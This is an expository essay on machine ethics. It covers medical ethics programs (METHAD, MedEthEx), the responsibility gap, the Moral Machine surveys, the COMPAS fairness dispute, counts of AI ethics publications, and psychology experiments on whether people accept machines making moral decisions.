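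At first, METHAD made one serious kind of mistake. When competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, as some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, its results were too favourable to treatment by 0.3 to 0.6. A program that adds up weighted influences would be expected to err in roughly this way, since a large enough benefit can outweigh the refusal. MedEthEx avoided the problem because a fully autonomous refusal was enough to satisfy one row of its rule. The team corrected METHAD by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive, which they could do only because they already knew what the answer should be.

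Agreement with ethicists is also a limited test of moral ability. Allen and two other colleagues had earlier considered a "Moral Turing Test", in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did. The machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance. They saw that this standard might be too low. METHAD's results have the same limitation, and no later event can show whether an ethics committee was right. METHAD's makers did not intend it to work unsupervised and suggested using it to train students or give families informal guidance.

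### The responsibility gap

If a machine makes a harmful decision, who answers for it? In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias, a former programmer, argued that sometimes nobody can. The argument, from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A driver whose brakes suddenly fail is not to blame for the crash.
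2. Some machines go on learning in use, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can, even in principle, predict what such a machine will do.
3. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
4. The machine can't take the blame in their place.
5. Society must therefore either give up these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do.

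The philosopher John Danaher called this "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but The Irish Times (2023) reported that researchers were by then debating it widely because of ChatGPT and similar tools.

The second premise is true of a learning machine's individual decisions, but responsibility doesn't always require that much foresight. An oncologist can't predict which patient will react badly to a drug, but she is still responsible for prescribing one she knows is risky. A hospital that installs a learning program may be unable to foresee a particular mistake, but it can foresee that there will be some, so it can be at fault for using the program without testing it or monitoring its results. Matthias's argument works best when everyone has taken reasonable care and the machine still does something nobody could have expected.

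A hospital could read MedEthEx's four rows before using them and check any piece of advice by hand. If it followed a bad row, it could hardly claim that the program was unpredictable.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argued that nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, and they can't control what it has learned since. The commander who sent it could not predict the attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. His conclusion is stronger than Matthias's because he added this premise about war. The premise is harder to apply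 to hospitals, which already accept that some patients die through nobody's fault.

One reply is that several people can share responsibility even if no single person controlled the outcome. Suppose a cancer program recommends treatment A far too often because its developer never collected data on lasting harm. The hospital never checks how patients fare years later, and the oncologist approves the recommendation without asking what her patient wants. Each of them did something wrong, and the harm needed all three. But sharing works less well when nobody knows in advance who has to check what. Analysts and decision-makers can each assume that a problem is the other's, as Bellenguez and colleagues observed. (Hospitals have a version of this difficulty even without machines, when a tumour board of several specialists recommends a treatment jointly.)

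Another reply came in 2015, when the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a military robot did. A hospital director could do the same for a cancer program.

Such an agreement can settle who must explain what happened, compensate the patient and prevent a repetition. It can't make the director guilty of a mistake she had no part in, any more than an innocent person becomes guilty by volunteering to go to prison for a friend. So if the gap is a lack of someone to blame, the agreement doesn't close it. Still, harmed patients often need an explanation and help, and the agreement may be enough to provide both if the director also has the power to withdraw the program. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems need not create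 a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

By Matthias's first premise, it is fair to blame a person for a decision only if she had enough control over it. Making the machine an advisor, which looks like the simplest solution, means that a person approves every decision, but it may not give her that control. An oncologist who has two minutes and no way to check a recommendation has hardly more control than the Patriot operators had, so it may be unfair to blame her even though she signed off on the decision.

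### Whether to build moral machines at all

In 2019 the ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged efforts to build "artificial moral agents", machines that make moral decisions. They argued that supporters had not given good reasons for building such machines, and that nobody should sell the machines until supporters had done so. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) lists the six reasons the pair rejected: that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that the public must be able to trust machines, that they would prevent immoral use, that they would reason better than people about morality, and that building them would help people understand morality.

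In response to the argument that machines with moral reasoning are inevitable, van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguished being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example was Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the call taker when someone may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but a person makes the final decision, so Corti has no moral role and doesn't need moral reasoning. Similarly, a therapy dog can comfort patients without moral reasoning.

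The eight people who replied agreed on little except that the research was worthwhile. Adam Poulsen wanted robots that care for people to use moral reasoning, within fixed limits, so that they could adapt to each person's values. He did not want it in surgical robots, where it might interfere with safety. Alan Winfield doubted that anyone should use moral machines in the real world but valued them as experiments. Ben Byford pointed out that cars and trading programs must often act before a person would have time to think.

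Fabio Fossa gave the most direct answer. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, then giving the whole task to an autonomous machine gives the machine a moral role, whether or not it can reason about morality. This seems right, because a program that orders treatment A without anyone's approval has settled a moral question, even if its software contains only survival rates. But his point doesn't show that hospitals should hand over the task. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that if a choice needs moral judgement, a machine should only advise on it, as Corti does.

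### Should machines act alone only where ethicists agree?

Susan and Michael Anderson, two of the creators of MedEthEx, also replied. They want people to blame a machine's designers and builders for its unethical behaviour. They recommend keeping people involved where "the ethics is not agreed upon". This looks like a way to choose whether a machine should be an advisor or the sole decision-maker, based on whether ethicists agree.

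Tolmeijer and colleagues object to rules of this kind. They argue that not acting is also a moral choice, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia shows, and that a ban on autonomous cars would give up the chance to prevent many accidents. But when a machine passes a decision to a person, someone can still make it. The objection is strong only where no one can decide in time, as in the dilemmas researchers have devised for self-driving cars, or where a drug pump must respond within seconds. An oncologist and her patient usually have days to choose between A and B, so the Andersons' rule is workable for them.

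Agreement is also not enough to justify letting a machine decide. Even if everyone agreed on the best meal for Moor's imaginary diner, the choice would still be hers. In cancer care, ethicists largely agree that a competent patient may refuse treatment, but this agreement leaves the decision to the patient and gives a machine no authority to make it for her.

MedEthEx's makers chose a dilemma on which ethicists mostly agree, and in 2006 they hoped that such agreement would eventually let machines do work that had seemed fit only for people. Yet ethicists who accept every row of the rule could still disagree about whether the singer's refusal is fully autonomous, and that judgement determines the rule's advice.

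Experts can also agree and be wrong. In the 1950s, many doctors thought it right to withhold cancer diagnoses from patients. A program trained on their consensus would have learned to do the same, and a hospital that required only expert consensus could have allowed this without consulting patients.

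## How academic attention grew after 2013

Machine ethics was still a small field when the old fear about jobs returned. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk from computers. Frey is an economist and Osborne a machine learning researcher, both at Oxford, and they reached the figure in five steps:

1. They took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that rates what each job requires.
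2. With other machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing ones they felt sure about.
3. They picked nine O*NET ratings for things computers did badly, such as handling objects in cramped spaces, being original, and persuading or caring for people.
4. A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that judges new cases by their similarity to labelled ones, learned how the ratings went with the labels. It then gave every occupation a probability of being automatable.
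5. They counted each occupation above 70% as high risk and added up the people who worked in them.

The 47% figure therefore depends on 70 judgements and a cut-off. It is an estimate of the share of jobs that technology could take over, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, though many readers took the figure that way.

The main criticism came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) in a working paper for the OECD. They argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering figures while another spends half of it with clients. When they applied Frey and Osborne's results to survey data on what individual workers did, the share of US jobs at high risk fell to 9%.

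American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, so mass unemployment has not arrived, although the two decades covered by the estimate are not over. The estimate looks less accurate about which jobs would go. In a summary of their work, *Improving technology now means that nearly 50 percent of occupations* (2013), Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace low-income, low-skill workers. They put the risk for software application developers at only 4%. Yet software development is among the occupations most exposed to today's AI, and the worry in 2026 is mostly about young people starting out in such work.

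*Stanford Releases AI Index 2026 Highlighting Key Industry Insights* (2026) lists a decline in entry-level jobs alongside AI's productivity gains. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed US jobs 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. This pattern is consistent with the 1966 commission on automation's view that technology did more to determine who was out of work than how many people were. However, Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, reported that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little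 exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

Frey and Osborne put the risk for physicians and surgeons at only 0.4%, which leaves open who will choose between treatments A and B.

### Whom a self-driving car should save

Self-driving cars brought that kind of question to a wide public, because there is no time to consult a person when a car is about to crash. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, reported six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. Participants imagined a car that could either run into pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

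In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When swerving would save only one pedestrian, approval was 23%. But many people who approved of such cars did not want to own one. In the last survey, participants rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 59 without government regulation and 21 if the law required cars to sacrifice passengers to save more people. The researchers warned that such a law could increase deaths overall by keeping people in more dangerous cars that they drove themselves. But participants were guessing about a product hardly anyone had used, and people may buy a car for reasons that a survey about crashes would not bring to mind.

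Awad and colleagues (2018), a group that included the same three researchers, then put the dilemma on a website. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, they reported about 40 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a series of 13 unavoidable crashes and chose who should die in each. The scenarios varied nine things:

- whether the car had to swerve;
- whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians;
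- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally;
- how many lives were at stake;
- whether they were human or animal;
- their age, sex, fitness and social status, which make up the other four.

The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When visitors had to choose between younger and older people in a crash, they spared the younger about three times in four, 49 percentage points more often than the older. This preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Visitors had chosen to take part, and those who gave details about themselves were disproportionately young, male and college-educated.

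In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) suggest deciding how to use such answers by comparing the level of agreement among experts with that among the public. If experts agree and the public is divided, policymakers should probably follow the experts and explain why. If experts are reasonably divided, it may be right to follow a public consensus, provided it does not come from prejudice.

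Germany had already produced a difficult test case for this proposal. In 2017 a national ethics commission ruled out choosing victims by age or other personal features, but could not agree on whether a car should favour its passengers or other road users. The website's visitors strongly favoured saving the young, which the commission had forbidden. They only slightly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers, the question the commission had left open.

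Critics object that these dilemmas are rare and misleading. A real car can usually brake, it can seldom predict a death with certainty, and it can't reliably detect a person's age, let alone their social status. Bonnefon and his co-authors reply that the dilemma worries buyers even if it is rare, and that people who reject self-driving cars because of it will lose the safety those cars could bring. This justifies studying buyers' fears, but it does little to show that the dilemma is a good guide to programming a car. If the fear is exaggerated, showing millions of people imaginary crashes might add to it.

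Their other, better reply is that cars distribute risk all the time, even without a crash. A car driving between a cyclist and a truck has to choose its position in the lane, and moving away from one brings it closer to the other, which shifts a little risk from one person to another. This answers the objection that the dilemmas are rare, but it strengthens the objection that the experiments mislead, because they asked about certain deaths, while lane position involves tiny probabilities. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five might still object to a car that passed a little closer to every cyclist. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that more realistic scenarios would have varied the chance of a collision.

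Choosing a cancer treatment is more like choosing a lane position than choosing whom to kill, because the outcomes are a matter of probability. But unlike the cyclist, the patient can say beforehand which risk she would rather take.

### Two kinds of fairness in a Florida court

A month before the car surveys came out, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that courts in several US states used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again. COMPAS was only an advisor, and a judge still made the decision. Reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years.

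The program was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but its errors differed by race. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that its scores meant much the same thing for both races. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Both sides' figures were correct.

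| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Rated high risk but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that proved right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those arrested again whom the program had rated high risk | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those *not* arrested again whom the program had rated high risk | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

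By Northpointe's measure the program treats both groups alike. By ProPublica's, a harmless person in group 1 is four times as likely to get a bad rating. The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group arrested again, *v* the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, and *s* the share of those arrested again whom the program had rated high risk. Then

false alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*.

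In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a result about risk scores applied to two groups with different rearrest rates. If high-risk ratings prove right equally often in both groups, and the same share of rearrested people in each had been rated high-risk, then the false alarm rates must differ, unless every high-risk rating proves right. Others proved related results. In Broward County, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. These are arrests, not crimes, so part of the gap may reflect where the police were looking.

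Meehl argued for formulas by counting how many predictions came out right. The COMPAS dispute showed that two formulas can be equally accurate but spread their mistakes very differently, so even a court that cares only about reoffending has to make a value judgement about who should bear the errors. A human judge who forecasts rearrest has the same problem, but nobody can easily calculate one judge's false alarm rate for each race. An advantage of using COMPAS was that its scores made the problem visible.

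Bonnefon and his co-authors think ProPublica's analysis probably set off the surge of research on fair algorithms. In some of that research, researchers asked people which kind of fairness they wanted, and the answers varied with the decision. For university admissions, people preferred similar admission rates across groups. For bail, they wanted equal false alarm rates, which was ProPublica's measure, and for loans they gave priority to applicants most likely to repay.

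### What the psychologists studied

Moral psychology had focused on people, animals and supernatural beings, and intelligent machines became a fourth subject. The *Annual Review* survey sorts the resulting experiments by the machine's role. A machine can be a moral agent, whose actions affect people, or a moral patient, which people treat well or badly. It can also be a proxy through which people act on one another, perhaps to hide their part in something unethical. The classification only organises the experiments and leaves open whether machines really are agents.

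Many experiments concern machines that do harm simply by making mistakes. People expect such machines to make very few. A representative sample of Germans thought human experts were wrong 20% to 30% of the time when predicting whether someone would default on a loan or reoffend, though the experts are probably wrong more often than that. The same people wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. A court that followed this standard could reject a program that made far fewer mistakes than its judges.

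When a self-driving car alone causes a crash, people blame it more than they would blame a human driver in a comparable crash. But when a car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the driver more. Nobody yet knows why, or whether the same happens outside traffic. If it does, an oncologist who approved a program's bad recommendation would take most of the blame, even if she had little chance to check it. People seem less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they don't think the machine meant to.

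Other experiments concern machines that must settle a moral conflict, as some already do. When a patient needs a kidney and a willing relative is a poor match, an algorithm can look for chains of exchanges among many such pairs. It balances up to a dozen priorities, including age, waiting time and how hard a patient is to match. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2018 that people are often uneasy about machines making moral decisions. One argument for letting them is that tragic choices hurt the people who make them, while a machine doesn't suffer.

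Psychologists have mostly studied conflicts over who gets a scarce resource, such as a kidney or safety on the road, because broad principles like dignity are hard to measure and trade off in an experiment. This left a gap that matters for cancer treatment, where choosing between two treatments usually means weighing two goods in one patient's life, without taking anything from another patient. A vote on whom to save is little help with that choice.

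### Counting the papers

Several groups have tried to measure how much researchers write about AI and ethics. *A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Chuang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) covers seven decades. In *Roboethics* (2023), Tyagi and Bhatnagar narrowed the subject to robots and checked their results for relevance. More recent counts include *Bibliometric insights into artificial intelligence’s ethical and social dynamics* (2025) and *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025). The largest is *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues, 2026).

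| Count | Database | Subject or search terms | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Microsoft Academic Graph | "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" | 1952 to July 2021 | 1,585 |
| Tyagi and Bhatnagar | Dimensions | Roboethics | 2005 to 2021 | 567 |
| *Bibliometric insights* | Scopus | Ethical and social aspects of AI | 2014 to 2024 | 234 |
| *Mapping Trustworthiness* | Web of Science | Large language models or generative AI, with trust or ethics | To February 2025 | 2,006 |
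| Tararina and colleagues | Web of Science | AI or chatbots, with ethics, morals or social effects | 2020 to March 2025 | 10,500 |
| Tararina and colleagues | Scopus | The same | 2020 to March 2025 | 9,860 |

The totals depend heavily on how the researchers searched and which results they kept. The same journal published the Scopus counts of 234 and 9,860 within five months of each other, and the larger count covers fewer years.

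Most of the counts rise, but at different times. Chuang and his co-authors found 147 papers from the 1990s, 453 from the 2000s and 720 from the 2010s, so the number tripled between the first two decades and then grew by 59%. Their search also seems to have picked up many ordinary robotics and medical papers, since a robotics magazine published the most papers and the most cited one appeared in *Annals of Surgery*. Papers on roboethics rose from 7.4 a year at the start of the period to 50.6 a year in 2017–2021. Working mainly from Scopus, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *AI Ethics*, divided two decades of research into three phases: an "incubation" phase from 2004 to 2013, then work on giving machines human-like attributes, and from 2020 an emphasis on AI designed around people's needs.

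The steepest rise came most recently, after ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar. In Web of Science, Tararina and her co-authors found 652 papers for 2020, 2,063 for 2023 and 4,296 for 2024. Some of these papers probably have little to do with ethics. The third-largest source was *BMJ Open*, a medical journal whose study plans have the standard heading "Ethics and dissemination" in their abstracts. A plan to test an AI that reads scans could match the search because of that heading alone.

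Researchers were also publishing more overall. Between 2013 and 2024, AI publications in computer science rose from about 102,000 a year to 258,000, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Computer science as a whole grew by 57% between 2020 and 2024, according to figures in *Reproducibility* (2025). The Web of Science count of AI ethics papers rose more than sixfold over the same period, so ethics very likely grew faster than the field, even after a generous allowance for false matches. The allowance can't be exact, because false matches from medicine would also increase as more hospitals tested AI.

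At general AI conferences, the number of papers on ethics has grown only about as fast as the total. Stanford HAI counted 329 papers on responsible AI at six conferences in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. But at the four general conferences among them, these papers made up about 8% of the total in 2025, much as in 2019. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers at leading AI conferences grew tenfold, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. Much of the new work on ethics went to new conferences. Two founded in 2018 to deal with AI's effects on society had published 1,775 papers by July 2025, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026).

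None of these counts separates out papers on whether a machine should make decisions about a person's life, health or liberty. "Responsible AI" is a much broader category. Of the 2025 conference papers, 641 dealt with security and safety and 248 with privacy and data, so a paper on stopping a chatbot from leaking passwords could count the same as one on who should choose a patient's treatment.

### Whether attention moved

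The claim that the debate moved from economics to ethics requires evidence that economic work on automation shrank, at least relative to ethical work. The counts can't show this because they leave economics out. The other evidence suggests that no such shift occurred. Frey and Osborne revived the argument over jobs at the start of the period in which ethics is supposed to have displaced it, and economists and central banks were still measuring AI's effect on hiring in 2026.

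The ethical work began before the economic argument had run its course. Wiener warned in 1960 about machines pursuing the wrong purpose, and *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) notes that critical analysis of computing is as old as computing. The people who joined after 2013 mostly came from moral psychology, philosophy and computer science, and had not worked on employment before.

One finding does fit the claim. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reports, 16% of organisations considered worker displacement a relevant risk of AI, compared with 30% for fairness and 36% for whether anyone can explain a system's output. But companies list risks to themselves, and they may have bought the system to cut jobs. Their employees might well rank the risks differently.

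After 2016, far more people studied the ethics of machine decisions, and they began to test by experiment what Weizenbaum and Moor had argued about from examples. These researchers joined those studying the economics rather than replacing them, so the usual claim that the debate moved from economics to ethics is only partly right.

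## Experiments on whether people want machines to decide, 2018 to 2025

In the surveys about self-driving cars, researchers asked people to choose whom a machine should save and assumed that the machine would act on the choice. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked whether people wanted machines to make such decisions at all.

Earlier research on predictions suggested that people might not want machines to decide. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for preferring a person's judgement to a machine's even when the machine's is at least as good. They had found that people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a person when they saw both make the same mistake. But *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice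 when they thought it came from an algorithm. That advice concerned estimates and forecasts, which someone can check against the facts, whereas Bigman and Gray studied decisions about life and liberty.

### Driving, parole, surgery and a drone strike

Most of Bigman and Gray's studies had about 240 participants, recruited online in the United States and Canada. Each participant read about one decider, either human or machine, and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it was appropriate for this decider to make the decision, that this decider should be the one to make it, and that others should forbid this decider to make it. The researchers reversed the last rating and averaged the three to get a permissibility score.

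The stories covered four kinds of decision:

- A human driver or a computer program makes the life-and-death decisions in a new model of car.
- A state committee of experts and community representatives, or a supercomputer called CompNet, decides which prisoners get parole.
- A car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him. The hospital can't reach his parents, so a doctor or a program called HealthComp decides, and chooses to operate.
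- An officer or CompNet orders a missile strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad.

| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Surgery | Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike | The missile misses the terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
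| Surgery | Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings varied. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

People seem to object to machines for reasons beyond expecting them to choose badly. In the last row, HealthComp made the same choice as the doctor and the child recovered, but participants still found the machine less acceptable. Another drone study, with 459 people, compared a failed strike with one that killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians. Success raised the ratings of both the officer and CompNet, but the officer averaged 3.53 across the two outcomes and CompNet averaged 1.90.

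In the stories with bad outcomes, participants read that the doctor or officer had a great capacity for compassion and that the machine was "totally lacking" in it. When Bigman and Gray repeated the study with the failed drone strike story but without these phrases, the officer scored 2.77 and CompNet 1.65, so the wording explains little of the gap.

The doctor's scores were not high either. The doctor scored below the midpoint of the scale when Jason died, and only 3.43 even when the operation succeeded. Some participants may have thought that nobody should take such a risk with a child without asking his parents. Like the choice between treatments A and B, the decision depends on a value judgement, in this case how to weigh a life with paralysis against a small chance of death.

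### Whether a missing mind explains the aversion

Bigman and Gray thought that people objected to machines making decisions because machines seem to lack a full mind. Research on mind perception divides a perceived mind into agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). In the parole study, participants rated CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for agency and the committee 3.88. For experience, they rated CompNet 1.20 and the committee 3.70.

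To test their explanation, they used mediation analysis, which splits a gap into parts:

1. Measure the whole gap in permissibility between the human and the machine.
2. Estimate how much of it goes with the machine's lower rating for agency.
3. Estimate how much goes with its lower rating for experience.
4. Whatever remains is the part that neither rating explains.

For parole, agency accounted for about half the gap and experience for about a tenth, and the rest was unexplained. For the failed drone strike, experience accounted for about two thirds and agency for about a sixth. For the successful operation, only agency had a significant effect. A perceived lack of mind went with lower permissibility in every study that measured it, but it isn't clear which part of the mind people care about.

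This analysis can't show that people object to machines making decisions because they see less mind in them. The same people rated the machine's mind and how permissible it was for the machine to decide, and someone who disliked the idea of a machine deciding might have rated its mind lower for that reason. A better test is to change how much mind people see. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to HealthComp speak, either in a flat voice or in an expressive one in which it claimed to have emotions. The expressive voice raised HealthComp's rating for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could be due to chance.

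Bigman and Gray suggested that a machine with feelings might also unnerve people and cancel any benefit. It is equally possible that the test was too weak, since 1.95 is still far below the rating people give a human. The approach worked better in a similar study with a human decider, where participants found it more permissible for an officer to order a drone strike when he was described as having a high capacity for thought (3.27 against 2.71) or for feeling (3.24 against 2.76). People seem to use perceived mind to judge who may make a moral decision, but giving a machine the appearance of feelings did not make it acceptable.

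### A machine that advises, or one that does better

In another study, Bigman and Gray gave 100 people the story about Jason and asked who should decide. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from HealthComp. So 96 wanted a person to have the authority, including 32 who didn't want the machine even to give advice that the doctor could ignore.

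Bigman and Gray advised caution about this small study. Participants also weren't told how good the advice was or whether the doctor would have time to check it. They chose an arrangement in which the doctor actually makes the decision, but research on automation bias shows that giving her the final say doesn't guarantee that she will.

People were much more likely to choose the machine when they read that it had a better record than the doctor. In a study of 201 people, half read that the doctor and the machine, HealthComp, each succeeded 75% of the time, and 7% of them chose HealthComp. The others read that HealthComp succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, and 72% of them chose HealthComp. The remaining 28% chose the doctor, even though at those rates the doctor would fail 20 more times in every 100 decisions. Some may have doubted the figures or thought that "success" left out something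 important.

The effect disappeared when people rated only one decider. Each of 409 participants read about either the doctor or HealthComp, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and all were told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The average permissibility rating was 2.49 for HealthComp and 2.94 for the doctor, and the higher success rate made no significant difference. HealthComp at 95% was rated 2.63, below the rating for an average doctor, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

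Bigman and Gray took this as a sign that the aversion is hard to change. But the better record did not significantly help the doctor either, so people weren't ignoring evidence only when it concerned machines. A success rate may mean little to someone with nothing to compare it to. A hospital board deciding whether to buy a program would probably see success rates for both the program and doctors, while a patient might see only the program's.

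### Choosing a decider and approving a decision

Bigman and Gray measured whether people thought a machine should make the decision, which is a separate question from whether the decision was right. Someone could approve of the operation on Jason and still object that a machine had ordered it, just as a court can reach the correct verdict in a case it had no authority to hear.

In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues measured approval of the decision itself in eight experiments with 5,837 people. Most of the experiments are set in 2051, when a man called Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A doctor or an AI finds that he will probably never regain consciousness, and his life support is then turned off or kept on. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed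 with statements such as "It is morally wrong to carry out such a decision."

Among 628 English speakers, approval of turning off life support was 0.76 points higher when a human doctor made the decision than when a robot doctor did. Among 301 Czech speakers, the difference was 0.52 points. Approval of keeping life support on did not differ significantly between human and robot doctors in either group.

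A general objection to machine deciders should lower approval of both decisions, so it would not predict this. Laakasuo and colleagues therefore regard the lower approval of certain decisions as separate from the effect Bigman and Gray found. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) describes a similar effect with money. People judged offering someone an unfair share even less appropriate when a machine did it on a person's behalf than when the person did it.

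In three of the end-of-life experiments, limiting the AI to a recommendation did not remove people's disapproval. In two of them, with Finnish and English speakers, approval of turning off life support was highest when a senior physician recommended it and a junior physician decided, lower when an AI made the recommendation, and lowest when machines did both. The third, with 1,154 people, also included a case in which a human advised a machine. Approval again fell as machines took over more of the work, but only when the decision was to turn life support off.

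This seems to contradict the finding that 64 people in 100 wanted the doctor to have HealthComp's advice. Part of the difference comes from what people were comparing. Bigman and Gray's participants could add a machine's advice to a doctor's judgement. In the end-of-life stories, the AI replaced a senior physician, leaving one doctor involved in the decision instead of two. People may welcome a program as an extra opinion but object when it replaces a colleague. A cancer hospital could use the same program in either role.

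The patient's wishes may matter too. In another experiment, a conscious, dying patient who could not breathe properly kept asking the doctor to end his suffering. The gap between human and robot doctors was no longer significant when the doctor withdrew treatment, but it may only have shrunk, since the plausible range ran from slightly favouring the robot to favouring the human by 0.70 points. The gap remained when the doctor withheld treatment, gave risky pain relief or administered a lethal dose.

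Competence explained some of the disapproval. When participants read that both doctors were highly competent, they approved of turning off the life support about equally whether the human or the AI decided. But keeping it on now got more approval when the human decided, which had not been the case before. In the last experiment, which had no human doctor, people slightly preferred an AI whose method was easy to explain. An AI with an unexplainable method would have to be about 12 percentage points more accurate to make up for it.

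Laakasuo and colleagues said that none of their hypotheses held consistently and that readers should treat the work as exploratory. They discuss the possibility that people want to play safe. If a machine is wrong about Andy's chances, turning off his life support kills someone who might have woken up, while keeping it on leaves time to correct the mistake. Anyone who trusts a machine's prognosis less than a doctor's would therefore have good reason to disapprove more when the machine turns off the life support. This explanation fits most of the results, but not the gap that appeared when two competent doctors kept the life support on.

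### When the decision affects someone else

All these participants judged invented stories, so their answers affected no patients. *Rage against the machine* (2018), by the economists Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which people could delegate tasks that affected third parties. According to *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), a later paper by Gogoll, Uhl and Till Feier, people were less willing to use a machine if its decisions could cost someone else money. Impartial observers also judged delegation to a machine rather critically.

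Neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor participants' trust in it could explain the result. Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people may have an aversion to machines in moral matters "per se". They did so by ruling out other explanations, but they may have missed the lack of mind that Bigman and Gray measured.

In the later experiment, participants could do a task themselves or delegate it, and another person's payment depended on the result. Of the 76 participants who could delegate to a person, 35 did, and of the 73 who could delegate to a machine, 41 did. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign of aversion to machines. Feier and colleagues also found that when the task went wrong, observers treated people more generously if they had delegated to a machine than if they had delegated to a person. This would give an oncologist a reason to let a program decide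 even if she trusted it no more than a colleague.

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found a clear preference for the machine in two experiments with 5,639 people. Participants could choose between two real charitable donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven children. They could also hand the choice to an AI or another participant. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

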